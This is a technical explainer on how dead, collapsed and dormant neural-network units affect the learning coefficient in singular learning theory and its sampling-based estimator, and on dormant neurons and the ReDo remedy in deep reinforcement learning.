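Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived λ exactly for a small network in which an output unit can fall silent. The network, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

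The main case has six features and two hidden dimensions. The matrix W has a column of two numbers for each feature, and b holds six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. Each input has a single nonzero feature, chosen at random, with a strength between 0 and 1.

Several of the solutions are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the six columns of W point to the corners of a hexagon and the network represents all six features. In the 5-gon, five columns form a pentagon, the sixth column is zero and the sixth bias is negative, so the sixth output is always zero. Chen and colleagues found λ = 8.5 for the 6-gon and λ = 7 for the 5-gon.

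Counting parameters reproduces both values. Rotating all the columns together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so one of the 18 directions is flat and the 6-gon has a coefficient of 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the two entries of the sixth column and the sixth bias are also free, which gives 14/2 = 7. The sixth bias can vary as long as it stays negative. The sixth column can vary because the sixth output stays at zero and the other five outputs, whose biases are about −0.28, do not respond to a small signal from the sixth feature. Each of these three parameters lowers the coefficient by the full 1/2, because this network uses W twice and so has no rescaling symmetry for individual units.

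The paper's appendix proves this by writing out the loss near the 5-gon. Up to a constant factor, this loss is the loss of the five-feature network plus a constant, and it does not depend on the sixth column or the sixth bias. Chen and colleagues also derived λ = 7 for the pentagon in the five-feature network. The network with a silent unit and the pruned network therefore have the same coefficient in this published case. The loss at the 5-gon is 0.069 rather than zero, so the equality does not require a realisable minimum.

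In a variant of the 5-gon, the sixth column is also zero, but the sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of the sixth feature. The sixth output is then a constant 1/12 instead of zero. Any change to the bias or the column now affects the loss, and λ is 8.5, the same as for the 6-gon. Neither version of the 5-gon represents the sixth feature, but λ is 3/2 lower in the original version because its sixth unit is silent.

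The learning coefficients of the 5-gon and the 6-gon also differ by 3/2, and the 6-gon has the lower loss, 0.048. Using the free energy formula with a correction for the prior, Chen and colleagues calculated that the 5-gon should be more probable below about 600 examples and the 6-gon above that. The main shift predicted by the theory occurred when they sampled from the Bayesian posterior.

### Three ways to contribute nothing

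A unit that responds to the data still contributes nothing to the output if all q of its outgoing weights are zero, but it affects λ differently from a dead unit. Its incoming weights and bias can change freely, because the network multiplies whatever the unit outputs by zero. Changing an outgoing weight, however, changes the network's output. For example, if the unit is max(0, x − 0.5), raising its outgoing weight from 0 to 0.1 shifts the output at x = 4 by 0.35. The loss rises quadratically in each outgoing weight, so the unit adds q/2 to λ.

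If the five spare units in the network with 20 hidden units were active but the network did not use their output, λ would be 85.5 instead of 83. Deleting them would lower λ by 2.5 without changing any of the network's outputs. The original and pruned networks therefore have the same λ only when the deleted units are themselves silent.

A collapsed unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, is more complicated. Consider first a unit with one input, one output and no bias, on data that include both positive and negative inputs. Its output is proportional to the product of its outgoing weight a and its incoming weight w, so the excess loss near the collapsed point behaves like a²w². This is the earlier example w₁²w₂², whose minima form a cross. In the square where a and w both lie between −1 and 1, its low-loss area has two parts:

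- For |w| below √ε, every value of a keeps the loss below ε. This strip has area 4√ε.
- For |w| between √ε and 1, the loss is below ε when |a| < √ε/|w|, an interval of length 2√ε/|w|. Adding up these intervals over both signs of w gives 2√ε log(1/ε).

The common factor √ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm in the second part gives m = 2.

Most of the low-loss area lies near the two axes, where one weight is close to zero and the other can be large. A measurement along the diagonal a = w = t misses this area and gives a different coefficient. The loss along the diagonal is t⁴, and a single parameter with a quartic loss has a coefficient of 1/4.

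For a collapsed unit with p inputs and q outputs, again without a bias, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* yields an upper limit on the unit's contribution to the learning coefficient of half the smaller of p and q. This holds for smooth activation functions with a nonzero slope at zero, such as SiLU, under some technical conditions. With 10 inputs and one output, a collapsed unit adds at most 0.5, compared with 5.5 for a unit in use.

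A trainable bias changes the result for ReLU. Suppose w, b and a are all zero and the inputs are x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The unit outputs zero on all four inputs whenever w + b and 4w + b are both negative. In the plane of w and b, these settings form a wedge with its tip at the collapsed point, and the wedge fills about 41% of any disc centred there. The loss does not depend on the unit's parameters anywhere in the wedge. The low-loss volume therefore shrinks no faster than it does for the pruned network, and the collapsed unit adds 0 to λ. The same holds for any bounded data, although the wedge may be narrower. Weight decay that shrinks all of a dead unit's parameters at the same rate moves the unit straight towards the tip of such a wedge, so the unit's contribution to λ remains 0 throughout.

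| Unit | Adds to λ | With 10 inputs, 1 output |
|---|---|---|
| In use | (p + q)/2 | 5.5 |
| Active, outgoing weights zero | q/2 | 0.5 |
| Collapsed, no bias, inputs in all directions | at most half the smaller of p and q | at most 0.5 |
| Collapsed, with bias, bounded data | 0 | 0 |
| Dead with margin | 0 | 0 |

### What a single direction can show

The difference between the diagonal and the full coefficient matters for interpreting the measurements Shirodkar published in July 2026. The method moves the weights of a frozen checkpoint a distance t along a chosen direction, then measures how sensitive the network's output is to further movement. The square of this sensitivity grows as t^(2(k−1)), so the slope on a logarithmic plot gives the order k. The coefficient of that direction taken alone is 1/(2k).

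For the scalar unit, the output along the diagonal is proportional to t², its derivative to t, and the squared sensitivity to t². So k = 2, and the direction's own coefficient is 1/4. A collapsed unit with a squared ReLU has k = 3 and a coefficient of 1/6. Shirodkar predicted these orders from the activation function and recovered them in small constructed networks. The method also recovered them in convolutional networks whose spare channels had died under weight decay, with k = 2 for ReLU and k = 3 for squared ReLU across three random seeds.

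An order therefore shows what kind of singularity a network has and where it is, which the LLC estimator cannot show. It does not give λ for the whole network, because λ also depends on how the directions combine. Shirodkar adds the coefficients of independent directions but takes the smallest where flat sets cross. In the scalar example, the lines a = 0 and w = 0 cross, and moving away from either line raises the loss quadratically, so each direction has k = 1 and a coefficient of 1/2. Two directions share the smallest coefficient, so the rule correctly gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

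This rule gave the exact learning coefficient in twelve simple models whose flat sets can be listed one by one. It failed on deep linear networks with more than one unit per layer, where the flat sets cross at angles to the coordinate axes. It gave 4 instead of 3/2 for layers of 2, 2 and 2 units, and 1/2 instead of 2 for layers of 3, 2, 2 and 3 units. Because the rule can overestimate or underestimate the coefficient, it is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

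Shirodkar also estimates λ by counting dead units. The estimate starts from half the number of hidden units and subtracts 1/2 − 1/(2k) (1/3 for squared ReLUs) for each dead one. This counts each unit as a single direction, although a unit has p + 1 + q parameters. Across seven small transformers, the estimates ranged from 7,952 to 8,186, while the LLC estimator gave values between 42 and 151. The two sets of values had a moderate rank correlation of 0.71. The estimate may help to compare similar networks, but its absolute values are not learning coefficients.

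A ReLU unit that is dead with margin has no finite order, because the loss does not change at all when the unit's parameters move within the margin. A search for finite orders can therefore miss the units that lower λ the most.

### Where dead units fit among the sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three structures inside a network that leave parameters free:

- **Dependent activations:** some weighted combination of a layer's activations is zero on all the data.
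- **Dependent gradients:** the same holds for the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's weighted sums.
- **Synchronised units:** two or more ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs.

A dead unit has both kinds of dependence in their simplest form. Its activation is zero on all the data, without being combined with any other unit's, so its q outgoing weights are free. The derivative of the output with respect to its weighted sum is also zero on all the data, so its p incoming weights and its bias are free. All p + 1 + q of its parameters are therefore free.

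Dead units are also synchronised with one another, because they are all active on the same empty set of inputs, but this adds no free directions. The formula for synchronised units gives a block of five up to 5² = 25 free directions, but all 60 parameters of the five dead units are already free. Bushnaq and colleagues warn against counting such directions twice. Their formula also covers a live unit, which counts as synchronised with itself and has one free direction, from the rescaling symmetry.

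The scheme is harder to apply to the other silent configurations. An active unit with zero outgoing weights has a zero gradient but a nonzero activation, so only its incoming weights and bias are free. For a collapsed unit, activation and gradient are both zero, and a count based on second derivatives would treat every parameter as free. This count is wrong for a unit without a bias, because the loss a²w² still rises when both weights move at once. Bushnaq and colleagues note that parameters that look free from the gradients can turn out not to be when higher-order terms matter. A dead unit with a margin doesn't have this problem, because the loss has no higher-order terms in its free parameters either.

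### The corner in the ReLU

The standard proofs in singular learning theory require an analytic loss, which is difficult to reconcile with units that output exactly zero over a range of inputs. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, whereas max(0, z) is zero for all negative z and positive for all positive z. A unit with an analytic activation function such as SiLU can stay very close to zero over a range of inputs, but it cannot output exactly zero throughout that range unless its weighted sum is constant there.

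The proofs need analyticity because they use resolution of singularities, a theorem about analytic functions, to rewrite the loss in new coordinates as a product of powers. Each coordinate then has an exponent r in the loss and an exponent h in the volume element, and λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/r. The loss a²w² is already in this form, with r = 2 and h = 0 for both weights. Both weights therefore give 1/2, in agreement with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The theorem may not apply to a ReLU network, because its loss can have different formulas on the two sides of a unit's boundary.

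At many checkpoints this causes no difficulty. On a finite dataset, the formula for the network's outputs changes only when some unit's weighted sum crosses zero on some example. Until then, the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, so the squared loss is analytic. The theory therefore applies near any minimum where no weighted sum is zero on any example. This includes minima with dead units, provided that the live units also meet this condition. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues showed that the loss is analytic at the 5-gon but not at the solutions with four corners, where several formulas meet. They derived λ exactly for the 5-gon but had to estimate it by sampling for the others.

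The volume definition also works on the boundary, because it measures how much of parameter space has low loss and needs no derivatives. For example, the single-parameter loss max(0, w)² has a second derivative of 0 to the left of w = 0 and 2 to the right, so no Taylor series describes both sides. Between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε for all w from −1 to √ε, an interval of length 1 + √ε. As ε shrinks, this length approaches 1 instead of 0, so λ = 0. The flat side determines λ, as it does for a collapsed unit with a bias.

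Computing λ from volumes does not by itself prove that Watanabe's free energy formula holds at such a point. For a dead unit with a margin, a proof for the pruned network is enough, because the likelihood does not depend on the unit's parameters within the margin, so they contribute only a constant factor from the prior. For ReLU networks more generally, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* credits Miki Aoyagi with deriving the learning coefficient in 2025.

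## Units that are almost dead, and what the estimator sees

A dead unit lowers the learning coefficient by the full count only if it has a margin on all the data, which can mean either the finite training sample or the whole distribution it came from. Training uses the sample, but Lau and colleagues define the LLC with the population loss, which is an average over the distribution. A unit can be silent on the sample and still respond to rare inputs from the distribution.

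### Silent on a sample, active in the population

The earlier unit max(0, x − 5) is almost dead when x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, because it responds only when x exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. There is a 75% chance that a sample of a million inputs contains none above 5. In that case the unit looks dead, and the loss on the sample is exactly flat along the unit's parameters until they move far enough to activate it. Over the population, however, its mean squared output is still nonzero, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. If its outgoing weight is nonzero, the unit adds (p + q)/2 = 1 to the λ of the population loss, as much as any other unit in use.

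A unit's silence on a sample limits how often it is likely to fire, but not how strongly it responds when it does. If the unit fires with probability p per input, it stays silent on N independent inputs with probability of about e^(−pN), so after a million silent inputs, a rate above three per million is unlikely. But a unit that outputs 1,000 on one input in a million has a mean squared output of 1, and it has a 37% chance of staying silent on a million inputs.

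### The coefficient at a chosen loss scale

Bushnaq and colleagues propose to measure the coefficient at a finite tolerance ε instead of taking ε to zero:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

The effective parameter count at a chosen tolerance ε is twice the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance, computed for the behavioural loss.

For max(0, x − 5), suppose that only the outgoing weight varies, by at most 1 in either direction, and that the network otherwise fits its target. Changing the weight by Δ raises the squared error by 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ × Δ². If ε is above 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, for example 10⁻⁶, every permitted value of the weight is good enough, so λ(ε) = 0. Below that, λ(ε) = 1/2, which is therefore also the limit as ε → 0.

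The paper's example is a single parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. When ε is far below 2c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/2)/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. When ε is far above it, the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. The paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4) and has c² in the denominator of the first formula for V(ε), but both appear to be slips. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.33 at the crossover of 0.0002, and 0.495 at 0.000001.

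Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem. They suggest basing it on the research question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random seeds, for example, ε could be about the size of the variation between the networks.

### What the sampler does at a dead unit

The LLC estimator has a loss scale of its own. At each step it makes the update

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s ξ

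where w* is the checkpoint, s the step size, γ the localisation strength and ξ standard Gaussian noise. After enough steps, an ideal sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), so it rarely goes where the excess loss is much more than 1/(nβ) per direction. Without the pull towards w*, its reading is exactly an average of λ(ε) with weights proportional to V(ε)e^(−nβε). For a million examples and β = 1/log n, the scale 1/(nβ) is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 700 times too coarse to register the outgoing weight of max(0, x − 5).

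A direction with loss cw² gives an ideal reading of ½ · 2nβc/(2nβc + γ). The table uses this formula for that outgoing weight, with γ = 1 and c set to its population value.

| Examples n | Expected inputs above 5 | Reading (limit: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.29 | 0.0014 |
| 10⁹ | 287 | 0.33 |
| 10¹² | 287,000 | 0.50 |

Suppose the unit outputs zero on every example in the sample. Its gradients are zero, so only the noise and the pull towards w* move its weights. While the unit stays inactive, these movements don't change the loss, and the unit adds nothing to the estimate. The drift may eventually raise the unit's weighted sum above zero on some example. The unit then contributes to the output through an outgoing weight that has also drifted. This usually raises the loss, and the gradient begins to counteract the drift.

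A model with two parameters shows how much this matters. Let the output be a·max(0, b) with a target of 0, and start at a = 0 and b = −M, so that M is the margin. The true coefficient is 0, whereas a unit in use would add 1/2. Numerical integration over the ideal sampler's distribution gives these values:

| Margin M | γ | nβ | Share of time awake | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 15% | 0.051 |
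| 1 | 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 0.06% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.004 |

A larger margin or a stronger pull keeps the unit inactive. Raising nβ, which lowers the temperature, also brings the estimate closer to 0 in the last two rows. Without the loss, the unit with M = 1 and γ = 1 would be active 16% of the time. The loss reduces this share because it confines a to a narrow range while the unit is active, so most of the available volume lies where the unit is inactive.

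### Chain length, step size and radius

Real chains are too short to behave like the ideal sampler along flat weights. After t steps, noise gives a flat weight a variance of (1 − e^(−γst))/γ around its starting value. The standard deviation first grows as √(st), then levels off at 1/√γ.

The next table gives this spread for three published settings. The first two are from Lau and colleagues, for a ResNet-18 and for a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. The third is from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). The last two columns give the resulting spread in the weighted sum of a plain ReLU unit without normalisation layers, one for a unit with a single input, x = 4, and the other for a unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1.

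| Network | s | Steps | γ | One weight | Sum, x = 4 | Sum, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 100 | 0.057 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Regression transformer | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 14 |

With the ResNet settings, a unit with one input and a margin of 1 would almost certainly stay inactive. With 1,000 inputs, the same margin is only 1.3 times the spread, so the unit could well reactivate. With the regression transformer's settings, either unit would reactivate easily. These figures are calculated from the update rule, and none of the experiments reported how often dead units reactivated.

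Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, because a chain that is too short gives too low an estimate. This check can mislead when a unit is dead, because the live weights may settle quickly and the loss level off when the dead unit's weights have barely begun to spread out. With the ResNet settings, a flat weight would need about 1/(sγ), or 5 million, steps to approach its full spread. A longer chain could therefore show a second rise in the loss when the unit becomes active.

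The step size s affects live and dead weights differently. For a live weight with loss cw², the finite step inflates the reading by a factor of 1/(1 − κ/2), where κ = s(nβc + γ/2), and the chain diverges when κ exceeds 2. For a dead weight, c is zero and κ is tiny, so a larger step only makes the weight drift faster. Researchers usually choose s by trying several values and looking for a range where the reading barely changes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* followed this procedure and used nβ = 30, which corresponds to a loss scale of about 0.03.

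Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers that adapt the step for each weight, as Adam and RMSProp do, stay accurate over a wider range of step sizes at very degenerate points. They tested this only on deep linear networks. In a ReLU network, such samplers would probably move a dead unit's weights much faster and reactivate it sooner, because they take larger steps where recent gradients have been small.

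The localisation strength also determines which solutions count as nearby. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball around a checkpoint cannot raise its coefficient. On the inputs 1 to 4, the active unit max(0, x − 0.5) with an outgoing weight of zero adds 1/2 to λ. But at a distance of 0.85 in the plane of w and b, the unit outputs zero on all four inputs and the loss is the same. If the ball reaches this region, the unit contributes 0 to λ. A sampler with γ = 1 can reach the region if it runs long enough, but one with γ = 100 rarely will. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) accordingly treats the localisation radius as an index of scale and the chain length as a check on consistency.

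### Readings from trained networks

There are few direct measurements at dead structures. Shirodkar ran the estimator on a small transformer that had learned modular addition, restricting the random walk to different sets of weights. The estimate was 116.7 for the whole model and 147 for one of its MLP blocks, the layers that contain the hidden units, so estimates for the parts do not add up to the estimate for the whole. For a single dead unit, the estimate was negative at every calibration setting.

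A true coefficient cannot be negative. The correct value for one dead unit is close to zero, so a small error could make the estimate negative, but the cause may also be systematic. Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate turns negative when the walk reaches a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and waking a dead unit can lower the loss in this way. The one-unit network that died after an oversized gradient step had a loss of 1.875, although other weights would have fitted its data perfectly. With nβ = 100, a walk that reached those weights would give a value of −187.5 there. Shirodkar does not say which explanation applies to the transformer.

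A whole dead block is easier to detect. Shirodkar compared transformers trained with seven optimisers, and in one group the scale of the normalisation layer before the MLP had collapsed to 3 × 10⁻⁹. The block's input no longer depended on the token, and altering the block's weights did not change the output. The estimator, restricted to this block, gave a median of 0.4 for this group, compared with 17 to 756 for the other six.

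The exact count predicts such readings poorly. Lau and colleagues' digit classifier has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, 1.9 million parameters and a reading of about 1,000. By the exact count, each live unit in the second hidden layer, with 1,024 inputs and ten outputs, adds (1,024 + 10)/2 = 517, so two such units would account for the whole reading. Most of the live units' parameters must therefore have had little effect on the reading at this scale and chain length, and one more dead unit would lower it by far less than 517.

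Such readings are also hard to check in ReLU networks, because the true coefficients are mostly unknown. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared the mini-batch sampler with a slower one that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This rules out mini-batches as a major source of error in that network, but both estimates could still be wrong if there is a region that neither sampler reaches.

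### Dormancy and flatness are different properties

The dormancy score depends on the size of a unit's activation, which can be rescaled without changing the network's function. In the earlier table of four units, the ordinary unit max(0, x − 0.5) had an average of 2.0 and the layer an average of 1. Dividing this unit's incoming weight and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function exactly the same, but lowers the unit's average to 0.02 and the layer's to 0.505. The unit's score falls from 2.0 to 0.04, so it becomes dormant at τ = 0.1. The unit that was dormant before now scores 0.2, so it no longer counts as dormant.

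Rescaling an active unit by a small enough positive factor takes it below any positive τ, provided that another unit in the layer stays active. It cannot make the unit dormant at τ = 0, because a positive factor never turns a nonzero output into zero. The rescaling also leaves λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects the constant in the volume law but not the exponent λ. Dormancy at a positive threshold is therefore not evidence of a lower λ.

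The estimator has this invariance only if its step sizes are adjusted to match the rescaling. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate, within statistical error. They had to set a separate step size for each layer's weights by hand, because the ordinary sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps.

Without the adjustment, rescaling a dead unit can make it activate. Dividing the incoming parameters of max(0, x − 5) by 100 reduces its margin at x = 4 from 1 to 0.01. Under the ResNet settings above, the spread in the weighted sum is 0.10, so the original unit would stay inactive, while the rescaled unit would soon activate with an outgoing weight 100 times as large.

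Flat weights do not imply dormancy either. If the unit max(0, x − 0.5) has an outgoing weight of zero, the loss is flat in its incoming weight and bias, but the unit still scores 2.0 because the dormancy score does not depend on outgoing weights.

### GELU and SiLU

Many recent networks use one of two smooth activation functions, GELU or SiLU. GELU outputs zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU outputs z/(1 + e^(−z)). Units with these functions cannot be dead with a margin, and how close they come depends heavily on the function.

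| Weighted sum z | GELU output | Its square | SiLU output | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.025 | −0.27 | 0.072 |
| −5 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| −10 | −8 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | −0.00045 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The squares show how much the squared error rises when the outgoing weight changes by 1 and everything else stays fixed. At the estimator's scale of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for a million examples, a GELU unit that stays near −5 is effectively dead. The square for a SiLU unit is still well above that scale at −5 and drops below it somewhere between −5 and −10. In the limit ε → 0, the parameters of both units generally count in full.

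Smooth units can still collapse, because GELU and SiLU are exactly zero at z = 0. Near that point GELU is roughly z/2, so a collapsed unit without a bias has an excess loss proportional to a²w², the product form discussed earlier. Shirodkar found the predicted order, k = 2, in GELU vision transformers trained from scratch with weight decay on 100 classes of ImageNet. A different vision transformer, pretrained on other images and fine-tuned, had no collapsed units. In each of its twelve blocks, the smallest combined weight norm of any hidden unit was at least 0.44 times the block's median.

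### The "Learning zero" objection

Dmitry Vaintrob's post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a broader criticism of singular learning theory that also centres on the gap between the limit and practical scales. Vaintrob accepts that the estimator is useful for measuring how the volume of low-loss weights changes at a finite scale, but disputes that exact singularities explain its estimates in realistic networks.

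The post's example network has one input, 128 tanh units, no biases and 256 parameters. Its target function is zero everywhere, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The limiting coefficient is 64, which matches 128 collapsed units that add 1/2 each.

Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, a sequence of increasingly wiggly functions that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The population loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh networks with weights between −1 and 1, the k-th squared coefficient shrinks roughly as e^(−π√k). With n examples, terms much smaller than 1/n do not matter. By this rule, only about ten terms matter at a million examples (the odd ones up to k = 19). If each acts as one quadratic direction, the estimator's reading is about 5 rather than 64.

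The number of relevant terms grows with the square of log n, and Vaintrob conjectures that the estimator's reading does too, until it levels off at 64. According to the post, reaching that level requires an astronomical amount of data. A sampling experiment agreed with the predicted growth, though Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

According to the post, ReLU's squared Hermite coefficients fall more slowly than tanh's, only as a power of k (about k^(−5/2)), so fine detail in the function becomes visible at much smaller n. The numbers for tanh therefore do not apply to ReLU networks.

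Vaintrob also argues that exact singularities are fragile, because a small change in the loss function generally destroys them. This argument applies to a collapsed unit, whose flat directions depend on weights being exactly zero. It applies much less to a ReLU unit that is dead with a margin, because small enough changes to the weights or the inputs leave the unit silent and the loss exactly flat. A rare input outside the range of the sample would destroy this flatness if it activated the unit, as any x > 5 does for max(0, x − 5).

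An earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, gives a reason to be careful with nearly silent units. It considers factorising a weight matrix whose singular values decline gradually, with no gap between large and small ones. Treating the small values as zero then fails to give even an approximately correct free energy. By analogy, counting nearly silent units as dead should work when a clear gap in activity separates them from the active units, but fail when activity declines smoothly across the layer. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) makes the related point that finite data leaves a range of weights plausible even in a model with no singularities.

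A commenter on *Learning zero* wrote that the post refers to an infinite-data limit where it seems to mean the difference between population and empirical loss. The commenter also pointed to a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet that studies how the estimate depends on such modes through an effective loss function. Murfet also helped introduce the LLC, so researchers in singular learning theory are already studying this dependence on scale.

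## Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence that silent units accumulate during training comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers usually identify them by their activations rather than by their effect on the loss. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to choose actions that earn more reward. A value-based agent estimates Q(x, u), the total future reward it can expect after taking action u in state x, with later rewards counting for less. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes these estimates with a neural network.

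No dataset contains the correct values, so the agent builds its training targets from its own estimates. If action u earns a reward r and leads to state x′, the target for Q(x, u) is

r + γ max_v Q(x′, v)

where the maximum is over the actions v available in x′ and the discount factor γ is slightly below one. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a best estimate of 10 for the next state, the target is 10.9. If training later raises that estimate to 12, the target for the same event becomes 12.88. DQN slows these changes by computing the targets with a delayed copy of the network, but the targets still shift whenever it refreshes the copy. The inputs shift too, because the agent's own actions determine which states it visits.

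### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues give unit i in a layer of H units the score

s_i = E|h_i| / ((1/H) Σ_k E|h_k|)

where h_i is the unit's activation and E is the average over a sample of states. The unit is dormant if s_i ≤ τ. Here is the calculation for a layer of four units:

| Unit | Average activation | Score | Dormant at τ = 0 | Dormant at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.00 | no | no |
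| 2 | 1.9 | 0.95 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Layer average | 2.0 | 1.00 | | |

Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but by their formula the scores average 1. Their thresholds make sense only if the average is 1. One of the thresholds is 0.025, and DQN's last hidden layer has 512 units. If the scores summed to 1, fewer than 40 of those units could exceed 0.025, so more than 90% of the layer would always be dormant.

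Because the score is relative, a unit can become dormant even if its own activation doesn't change. If the average activation of unit 1 rose from 6 to 80, the layer average would be 20.5 and the score of unit 2 would fall to 0.093. Some later work doesn't divide by the layer average. For example, *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites the same score but counts units whose activation is below a fixed number such as 10⁻⁵, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those based on the relative score.

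### Why dormant units accumulate

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN agents on Atari games, with five random seeds per experiment. At τ = 0, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training in DemonAttack and Asterix, the two games they examined most closely, and in other games. The share also rose with DrQ(ε), a value-based method designed to learn from less data, and with SAC, an actor-critic method tested on simulated robots. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value.

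To find the cause, they compared settings in which the inputs, the targets or both stayed fixed.

| Training | Inputs | Targets | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN playing the game | changing | changing | increase |
| Agent learning from recorded play | fixed | changing | increase |
| Agent learning from recorded play | fixed | fixed, random | fewer than with changing targets |
| CIFAR-10 images, original labels | fixed | fixed | decrease |
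| CIFAR-10 images, reshuffled labels | fixed | changing | increase |

The experiment with recorded play isolates the effect of the inputs by training the agent on a fixed dataset, so that its actions cannot change its inputs. Dormant units still accumulated. The image experiment isolates the effect of the targets by removing the agent. It used 10,000 images and ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. When the experimenters reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the number of dormant units jumped at each reshuffle.

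Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing targets are the main source of dormancy. Their experiments show convincingly that dormancy can occur without changing inputs. The evidence about targets is less clear, because random targets differ from an agent's usual ones in other ways besides stability, and reshuffled labels change much more abruptly than an agent's estimates. The experiments also don't rule out other causes, such as the large input offset in Norton's agents.

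Sokar and colleagues also tested whether dormant units recover. They compared the units dormant at a given time with those dormant earlier, using the overlap coefficient, which is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the smaller set. If 20 units were dormant earlier, 30 are dormant now and 18 are in both sets, the overlap is 18/20 = 0.9. The overlap rose during training, but some of the rise could come from the growing number of dormant units, since two random sets that each contain 60% of a layer have an average overlap of 0.6.

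In a stronger test, Sokar and colleagues permanently pruned every unit they found dormant during training, and the agents scored as well as before. Removing a unit that outputs zero has no immediate effect, but it should have lowered the score later if many of these units would otherwise have recovered and become useful.

Units do recover in some other agents. Norton trained six agents on Pong and six on Breakout with trainable encoders, and counted a unit as live if it was active on at least 1% of the screens. Within about 0.5 million steps, the number of live units in the 64-unit layer after the encoder fell to between 15 and 23. By 50 million steps, it had risen to 63 or 64 in Pong and to between 43 and 55 in Breakout. Over the same period, the offset of the encoder's outputs fell sharply, which could have reactivated the units, but Norton did not test this.

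Sokar and colleagues also varied the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step in the game. DQN normally makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. At ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, more units became dormant and scores dropped. The amount of experience was the same at every ratio, but the experimenters also refreshed the delayed copy more often at higher ratios, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra updates from that of faster-changing targets. At a ratio of 1, dividing the learning rate by four reduced dormancy and improved scores, but many units still became dormant.

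In a last experiment, they trained a DemonAttack network with many dormant units to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. These targets were fixed, so any difficulty had to come from the state of the network. The network's performance deteriorated, while a freshly initialised network kept improving on the same task. The old network also differed from the fresh one in its other weights, so the comparison does not show that dormancy caused the difficulty.

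### Recycling dormant units

ReDo (recycling dormant neurons), the remedy that Sokar and colleagues propose, adds a periodic check to ordinary training:

1. Update the network with the usual loss.
2. Every 1,000 steps, compute the score of every hidden unit on a batch of 64 states.
3. If a unit's score is at or below τ, redraw its incoming weights from the distribution used at initialisation.
4. Set that unit's outgoing weights to zero.

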